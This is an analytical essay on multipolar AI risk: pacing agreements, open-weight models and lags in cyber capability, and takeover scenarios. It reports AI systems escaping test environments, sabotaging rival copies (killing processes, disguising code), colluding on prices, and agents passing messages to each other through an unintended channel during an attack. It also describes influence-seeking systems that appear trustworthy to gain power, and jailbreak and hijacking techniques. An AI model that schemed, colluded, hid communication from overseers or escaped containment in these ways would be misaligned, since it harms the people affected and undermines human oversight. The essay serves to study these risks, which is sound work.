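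Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had made a more specific proposal earlier that month. He wants a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, it would vet frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary. The industry would fund it, technical experts would staff it, and the US government would oversee it (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026)).

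A common test would address the problem in the race model directly, because no developer that had to pass it could get ahead by skipping it. But it would not affect developers outside its reach, and the usual objection is that China would catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible, but Chinese developers also do their own research, so they would probably slow down less than the Americans, and the gap would shrink.

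American competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to delay their products could look like a cartel. AI companies have asked for an exemption, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a "ruse". Askell and colleagues had pointed out that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else. That argument is easier to defend for a shared test than for an agreement on how fast to improve, which would also protect the leading companies' position.

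OpenAI moved towards shared limits during the autumn. On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it asked for common measurements and incident reports. In October, Sam Altman described to staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that it would be hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one. By the start of December, OpenAI was proposing a series of capability thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI did not say where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose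 ground, and said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position.

OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time, as a step towards a common measure of progress. In the race model, teams take fewer precautions when they know how close their rivals are, so publishing capability scores without an agreement to slow down could make the race worse. But such an agreement needs a common measure, because otherwise nobody can tell who is breaking it. Armstrong and colleagues noticed the same difficulty and warned that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Incident reports are less likely to worsen the race, since they reveal more about a rival's safety than about its lead.

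In early November, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of ideas but no clear rules. A week later, on 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

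Google's absence probably doesn't mean it opposes outside testing, since Hassabis had proposed a stricter version four months earlier. The Paris Call is less demanding than his standards body would be, and it doesn't oblige anyone to delay a model. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore gave up little by signing, and we can't infer from their signatures whether they would keep to an agreement that let a rival get ahead.

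## What open-weight models change

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and the US government could take Claude Fable 5 off the market, because the developers still controlled every copy. Moonshot gave up that control over Kimi K3.1 Pro when it published the weights in November 2026. Anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, whatever Moonshot or the signatories of a future safety agreement decide.

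According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with their copies, ban those who misuse them or withdraw the model. People can also remove the model's built-in safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests. A company that hosts the model for others can still monitor its own customers, but those customers can use the same weights elsewhere.

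### More owners than developers

When developers publish a capable model's weights, people who couldn't train such a model can still control one. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of 18 H100 chips. Few hobbyists can afford that many chips, but a university, a mid-sized company or a criminal gang could rent them. Training a rival model takes far more. After a while, weaker hardware can run an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

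There can therefore be four developers within three months of the frontier and thousands of independent owners of a model not far behind it. The owners don't need permission to use the model, so no company or government can keep that level of capability to itself. But an owner with 18 chips can run only a few copies and can't train the next model. Publishing weights lets everyone else do more, but it doesn't limit a leader with a better model in-house, which is still just as far ahead.

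Open-weight models also complicate the shared limits that developers discussed in 2026. An agreement among a dozen companies could still cover the training of new models, but a rule about how people use existing ones would have to apply to every owner. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

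### The lag as time to prepare

Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so most of the protection has to come before publication. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders with access to them can find and repair weaknesses. Once open-weight models catch up, attackers may have a comparable model without the safeguards.

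Several groups have estimated how long that period is for hacking. AISI gave models 70 security tasks and had them attack simulated networks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combined several hacking tests into one scale. Lee and Barry (2026) used a similar method with a newer model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October.

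| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed models at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | the best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

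AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so by its own tests the lag has shortened. Epoch's higher figure doesn't show that the lag has since grown again, because Epoch used different tests. Epoch's figure also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. That model is only about three months behind on general ability, but general scores are a poor guide to hacking ability.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that because of progress in open-weight models, the debate about who should have access to Anthropic's most capable hacking model no longer mattered. That seems too strong, because restricting a model is still worthwhile if it delays attackers by six months and defenders use that time.

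### What the network test says about later models

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder test network, which imitates that of a company doing sensitive research. Its builders hadn't deliberately left a way in, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without being given any passwords for them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

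Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra came out about five months apart. In that time, the best closed models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to reliably beating a hardened one. Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by longer than that.

If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would arrive in March or April 2027, and one as good as GPT-6.2 Astra in May or June. But AISI warned that its measurements couldn't predict whether later open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its index of hacking ability, so open-weight models that stayed six or seven months behind the old trend would need more than a year to match it.

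Scores from July also suggest that the jump was hard to copy quickly. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. But followers might repeat a jump faster than the trend implies once they know how the leaders did it, as happened with reasoning models. The spring of 2027 is therefore a poor forecast of when followers will match the jump, though it is a reasonable date for defenders to plan around.

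It is also unclear how much damage such a model could do. AISI turned off the safeguards of the models it tested, so the results overstate what the public can do with the versions OpenAI sells. This caveat would matter much less for an open-weight model of the same ability, because its users could remove the safeguards. The other caveats would still apply. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' standard defences for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

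The test therefore shows that careful design isn't enough to protect a network when nobody is watching it, and this holds whether the attacking model is open or closed. It doesn't show that an equally capable open-weight model could break into a well-defended bank.

### How defenders use the time

OpenAI has tried to give defenders a head start. In August, a few days after announcing that it was delaying Astra, it gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had complained that the standard models refused too many legitimate requests.

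Finding a weakness before attackers do helps only if the fix reaches users in time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could work out an attack from a published security fix before users had received the update. Developers of open-source software have to publish a fix to distribute it, so attackers can study the fix to find the weakness. Preparation is therefore finished only when users install the update, which may be long after it was written.

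People disclosed so many serious vulnerabilities in October 2026 that some called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views on open models because of this surge. He guessed that much of the activity was people hurrying to repair the internet, and he took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Closed models can find vulnerabilities too, so the surge alone is weak evidence of how much open weights contributed.

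### The most optimistic developer decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each act alone in a way that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic of them decides for all, and that person has probably overestimated the benefits.

Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1. Each developer able to publish it estimates this value with a random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1) and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single developer will make that mistake 16 percent of the time. If n developers make independent errors, the chance that at least one publishes is

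1 − 0.84ⁿ,

which is about 40 percent for three developers, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten. Nobody in the example is careless. With five developers, the highest of the five estimates averages about +0.16, so the most optimistic one typically sees a small benefit.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think. If the five developers followed a majority vote, they would publish the harmful model only 3 percent of the time. Without a vote, each could raise the benefit it requires before publishing from zero to about 0.8, which would bring the risk back to 16 percent.

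By the same arithmetic, having many developers helps when publication would be good. If the value were +1, a single developer would wrongly hold the model back 16 percent of the time, but all five would do so only about once in 10,000 cases. The curse is therefore an argument against leaving irreversible and harmful releases to individual judgement, but people usually disagree about whether a given release is harmful.

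Real developers' errors aren't independent, because they read the same test results and share many assumptions. This lowers the risk from adding another developer. Commercial interest may raise it, since a company that needs customers might publish a model it suspects is harmful. If the developers now within a year of the frontier keep improving, ten companies will be able to make a decision within about a year that three can make today. In the example, that increase raises the chance of a harmful release from 40 to 82 percent.

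It is unclear whether developers are publishing a smaller share of their models. The House report said that China's "monetization phase has begun", and a company with profits to protect has more reason to keep its best model closed. But the report also said that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price customers wanted, and less than two weeks later Amazon published Ergo. The share may not matter much for this risk, because one strong release has more effect than a hundred weak ones. A fall in the share wouldn't help if the most capable of the developers willing to publish kept doing so.

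### What people gain from open weights

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without asking Z.ai. To measure the full abilities of closed American models, it used versions with some safeguards turned off, which the public can't get. METR needed an agreement with Anthropic before it could investigate inside the company. Open weights let outsiders examine a model's internal workings without such arrangements, and AISI says some of its safety research depends on this. But outsiders still can't tell from the weights what data the developer trained on.

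Open-weight models also make users less dependent on a few companies. Users can keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change. When Fable 5 went off the market in June, its customers had to switch to something else, but anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware could have kept using it. For a government outside the United States and China, running an open-weight model may be the only way to have a capable model that neither country can switch off.

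The House report is more pessimistic and describes open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It compares the strategy to the spread of Huawei's cheap telephone equipment through American networks, which then cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because owners can inspect and modify a model's weights and keep using them after a dispute with the developer. They would still depend on that developer for the next version if no one else published anything as good.

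### What developers test before publishing

For an open-weight model, testing before publication is the developer's last chance to find a problem and act on it. The developer also needs to test modified versions, since others can alter the model once it is published. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what an attacker might do. It judged that even this version stayed below the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

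Z.ai published much less about GLM-5.2. It reported coding results and placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but gave no results for safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker uses hidden text to make a model work for them. CAISI measured all three. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones, and it resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models tested.

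The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, a worse result than CAISI's. The two findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled CAISI's attack-development tasks more than its openly malicious questions. Neither set of refusal rates is a good guide to what a determined attacker could get the model to do, since CAISI notes that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

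There are some signs of improvement. In September 2025, CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for American models. GLM-5.2 resisted such tricks moderately well. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai then delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, to finish safety work. By mid-October, Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking, so the delay was fairly short. A short delay can still be useful if the developer changes what the model can do, but if the developer only trains the model to refuse more requests, others can undo the work.

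### Faults that no one can recall

So far the danger has come from people who want to do harm, and a perfectly obedient model would serve them best. Misalignment is a separate problem that also affects open-weight models. A model can go beyond its instructions even when its owner means well. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that, according to a security company, Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment in August, much as American models had.

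The lag helps with misalignment for a different reason than with misuse. When an open-weight model is several months behind the best closed models, defenders can use those stronger models to monitor it or repair damage it causes. Public weights also give outsiders a better chance of finding a fault and understanding its cause.

Correcting the fault is harder. Anthropic could respond to Mythos 5's attacks by monitoring its models more closely and improving the next ones. Moonshot could publish a corrected Kimi, but it couldn't replace the copies people had already downloaded or make anyone install a monitor. Each owner would have to hear about the fault and decide to act on it, and nobody has a list of the owners in much of the American economy.

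## Harm that arises between many AI systems

A misaligned model can do damage by itself, no matter who owns the copy. People could also lose control of the future through the combined effect of many AI systems, with none far ahead of the others. In some versions of this argument, every system does roughly what its owner asked.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive accounts of AI risk, in which an abrupt event brings catastrophe, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative account, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption slowly weaken society until it collapses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that accumulative loss of control involves many agents and has no single defining event. Bostrom's scenario is decisive, but an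 accumulative path can also end suddenly, so the two differ more in how the danger develops than in the outcome.

### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* begins with the limits of trial and error. A system used to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is much harder to learn this way, because nobody can quickly measure the result. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime.

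Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Companies that pursue profit end up manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures. For a while, people notice and choose better measures. Eventually that job becomes too complicated, so they hand it to AI systems trained by the same trial and error. Christiano expects there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a time. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

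In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared this to delegating the world's work to 100 billion new employees. He said people could not easily reverse the decision, because almost everyone doing that work would oppose reversing it.

People could also use AI to protect themselves. An honest assistant could tell Bob that a campaign was manipulating him, and auditors with good AI could catch a police force that hid its failures. But developers would first have to train an assistant to be helpful in ways they can't easily measure. If they trained it on Bob's approval instead, he might feel well informed without being so. Having several developers helps if one of them builds a more honest assistant and buyers can tell that it is more honest, but not if they all train on approval.

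More systems also mean less human attention for each. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI if there are fewer systems and more human labour goes into each. But this problem comes from having many deployments, so it could also arise if a single dominant company ran thousands of systems with hardly anyone watching.

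### Failing together

The second half of the 2019 essay is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of ways to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence has reason to score well, because developers give more work to systems that do. Its scores therefore look the same as those of a system that wants what its developers want. If developers favour systems that seem trustworthy, the best way for a system to gain influence is to seem trustworthy.

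Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it "very plausible" that it would by default. He also saw reason for hope, because training changes a system gradually and the system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from scheming.

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems mostly behave well while people can still replace them. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. The real danger comes once society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at the same time, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set it off. A few systems stop cooperating, the disruption spreads, and others then have more to gain by defecting as well. The blackmail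 tests showed that separately built models can fail together without a shared plan.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, commented under the essay that phrases like "correlated automation failure" mislead readers into thinking that no robot armies take over. Kokotajlo had defended the single-leader scenario in 2019, but in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he wrote that the most plausible route to doom was now "maybe a version of" correlated automation failure. He explained to a reader that he meant the more violent version, in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and launch a coup against the human order.

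This change of mind is smaller than it seems, because a coalition of AI systems could have a decisive advantage over humanity even if no single system had one over the rest. The coalition could also consist entirely of one company's models. Having several developers may not prevent the disaster in this scenario, though it doesn't cause it.

Garfinkel makes the best case for optimism, which is that small failures come first and AI can help people watch for larger ones. Christiano anticipated both points. He argued that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may never find the will to pay for expensive precautions. He also argued that only AI systems could monitor systems cleverer than people, and that these monitors might seek influence themselves. A monitor from a second developer could make a real difference here, if it doesn't have the same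 fault.

### Companies that automate one after another

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, put more of the blame on competition. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a story he calls the Production Web, in which several companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and businesses that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin trading with each other, and soon they can supply all their own needs.

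These companies also sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so courts that look for harm to consumers find no reason to intervene. By the time people are certain that the companies aren't serving humanity's long-term interests, the factories are too well defended and too important to daily life to shut down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

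In another version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original the companies stop using banks. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold one person back. Likewise, if regulators shut down one company's AI, a competitor would take over its business.

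But a company whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast. Its shareholders need oxygen, so the company would have reason to use its wealth and influence to protect the supply. This doesn't happen in Critch's story because the companies' objectives are by-products of training that nobody understands. The Production Web is therefore a story about misalignment as well as competition. Competition explains why owners would hand over control before they knew what the companies' objectives were.

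Owners with perfectly obedient AI could still harm each other. Each might want all companies to stop draining a river, but would lose money by stopping alone. Governments often solve such problems with laws, and well-advised owners would have good reason to ask for one. Critch replies that countries with looser rules would attract the companies and grow faster until the stricter countries loosened theirs too. That makes it a problem of international agreement, which is difficult but familiar.

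In his "flash war", two countries, each hoping to deter the other, build AI systems that detect attacks and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. This could happen even if neither system had misaligned objectives. Keeping people in the loop wouldn't help if they had orders to retaliate whenever the system reported an attack. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, and so would an arrangement that didn't rely on threats of instant retaliation.

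### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Its main premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice help, but the paper suggests that the need for human work may matter more. Labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output.

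If AI replaces most workers, as in Bostrom's multipolar scenarios, the workers' spending has less effect on what the economy produces. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to the public. An automated army also has no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

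Even a well-functioning state may fail to correct an unhealthy economy, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have less and less say in where the world is going. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs.

Property and law are the main reasons to doubt this. People who own shares in AI companies would still receive an income, and people who can vote could tax the owners and share out the proceeds. Pensioners already live on other people's work, and their right to it has been fairly secure. But they live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well such rights would survive if the state needed almost no one's work.

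Aligned assistants are also only a partial answer. A billionaire's assistant would be as loyal as everyone else's but have far more resources. If AI systems reliably obey their owners, some people remain in control, and the danger is closer to extreme inequality than to the disempowerment of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition forces even the owners to delegate, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose to those that don't. That is plausible for everyday decisions, but it is less clear why owners would have to give up the right to replace their AI or change its goals.

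Jedlička instead objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, as if society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people would probably organise against it, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity. This possibility makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not necessarily make a good outcome more likely, since the upheaval could include major conflict. Resistance would also have to come early, because strikes achieve little once employers no longer need the workers.

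### What models do to each other

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, they have different goals and end up with a result that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete.

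Researchers tested miscoordination with two driving models. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, although each was right by the convention it had learned. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers had built in the mismatch, so the result shows how such a failure works but not how common it would be.

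Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with GovSim, a benchmark in which copies of a model share a resource such as a fishing lake. Each copy does better in the short run by taking more, but the resource collapses if together they take too much. The best of the 15 models tested, all of them now old, kept the resource going in only 54 percent of runs.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of newer models. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of the system, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes, and disguised their own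 code as a rival's.

With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or didn't end. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though often after the Mythos models had locked the others out. All three copies had legitimate instructions, and the conflict arose because people hadn't coordinated their requests.

Cooperation can end a conflict between AI agents, but it can also harm people. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

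Those sellers were all copies of Claude, so their similarity might explain why they colluded. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Jun Yeong Lee, 2026) tested this with cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Each unit cost 1.00 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05.

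It is hard to keep prices that high. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduces each rival's to 0.08. Lee measured collusion as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel.

| All four sellers use | Δ |
|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 |
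| Gemini | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| GPT | none, because prices drifted too high even for a monopoly |

Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times. Markets with models from two developers were not reliably more competitive than markets with models from one. Adding Gemini, which started with the highest prices, increased collusion, while adding Claude reduced it. Only the market with one model from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. This mildly supports diversity, but which models were in the market mattered more than how many developers had made them.

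These results are far less severe than the outcomes in the stories by Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues. Lee used each developer's cheapest model, with reasoning turned down as far as possible, and found inflated prices in an imaginary market, not a loss of human control. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. Still, the experiments show that testing models one at a time isn't enough to predict how they will behave in a group.

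Some evidence of collusion comes from outside the laboratory. Many German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that this raised margins by 28 percent where two stations competed, and Lee adds that margins rose only when both had adopted the software. The software was much simpler than a language model, so collusion doesn't require advanced AI.

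A more worrying case is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson explains that OpenAI's agents left each other messages through a channel nobody had intended for messages, and that some reasoned that they should continue because others were doing the same. There is no public evidence that any of them tried to stop or report the attack. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have reinforced bad behaviour more than it caused it. This looks like a small example of AI systems failing together, although all the agents came from one developer. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family.

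### Whether the risk has moved

The evidence supports only a weak version of claim 5, that risk moves towards competition and structure. Competition is now a serious source of danger, as the exceptions for rivals in developers' safety rules show. But Garfinkel's claim was about relative importance, and misalignment hasn't become less important. The worst known incidents of 2026 began with models that went beyond their instructions, and any negligent developer could have caused them even without competitors. Christiano's and Critch's stories also depend on misaligned systems, so they don't fit neatly under either structural risk or misalignment.

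A list of incidents will also underestimate structural harm. It can include a break-in, which has a date, a victim and a model that did it, but there may be no incident to report when people slowly lose influence over their government. The shift Garfinkel expected could therefore be further along than the record suggests, though this only adds uncertainty and isn't evidence for the claim.

Whether a multipolar world is safer overall is a separate question. Let p be the chance that one system gets far ahead, D the chance of catastrophe if it does, and M the chance of catastrophe if none does. The total risk is

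pD + (1 − p)M.

Suppose D is 20 percent and M is 5 percent. If p falls from 60 to 20 percent, the total falls from 14 to 8 percent. If M is also 20 percent, the total stays at 20 percent whatever p is. Good evidence that no single system will dominate is therefore reassuring only if M is smaller than D. Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues describe other routes to catastrophe, which are reasons to think M, and therefore the total, is higher than it would otherwise seem.

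Slow progress probably reduces both D and M, but not equally. If a single system improves slowly, people have time to notice and stop it. Competitive pressure can continue at any speed, although slower change gives governments longer to respond. If progress stayed gradual, harm from many systems could become a larger share of a smaller total, which would be the good way for claim 5 to come true. Nobody has measured D or M, and the 2020 survey had no questions about either.
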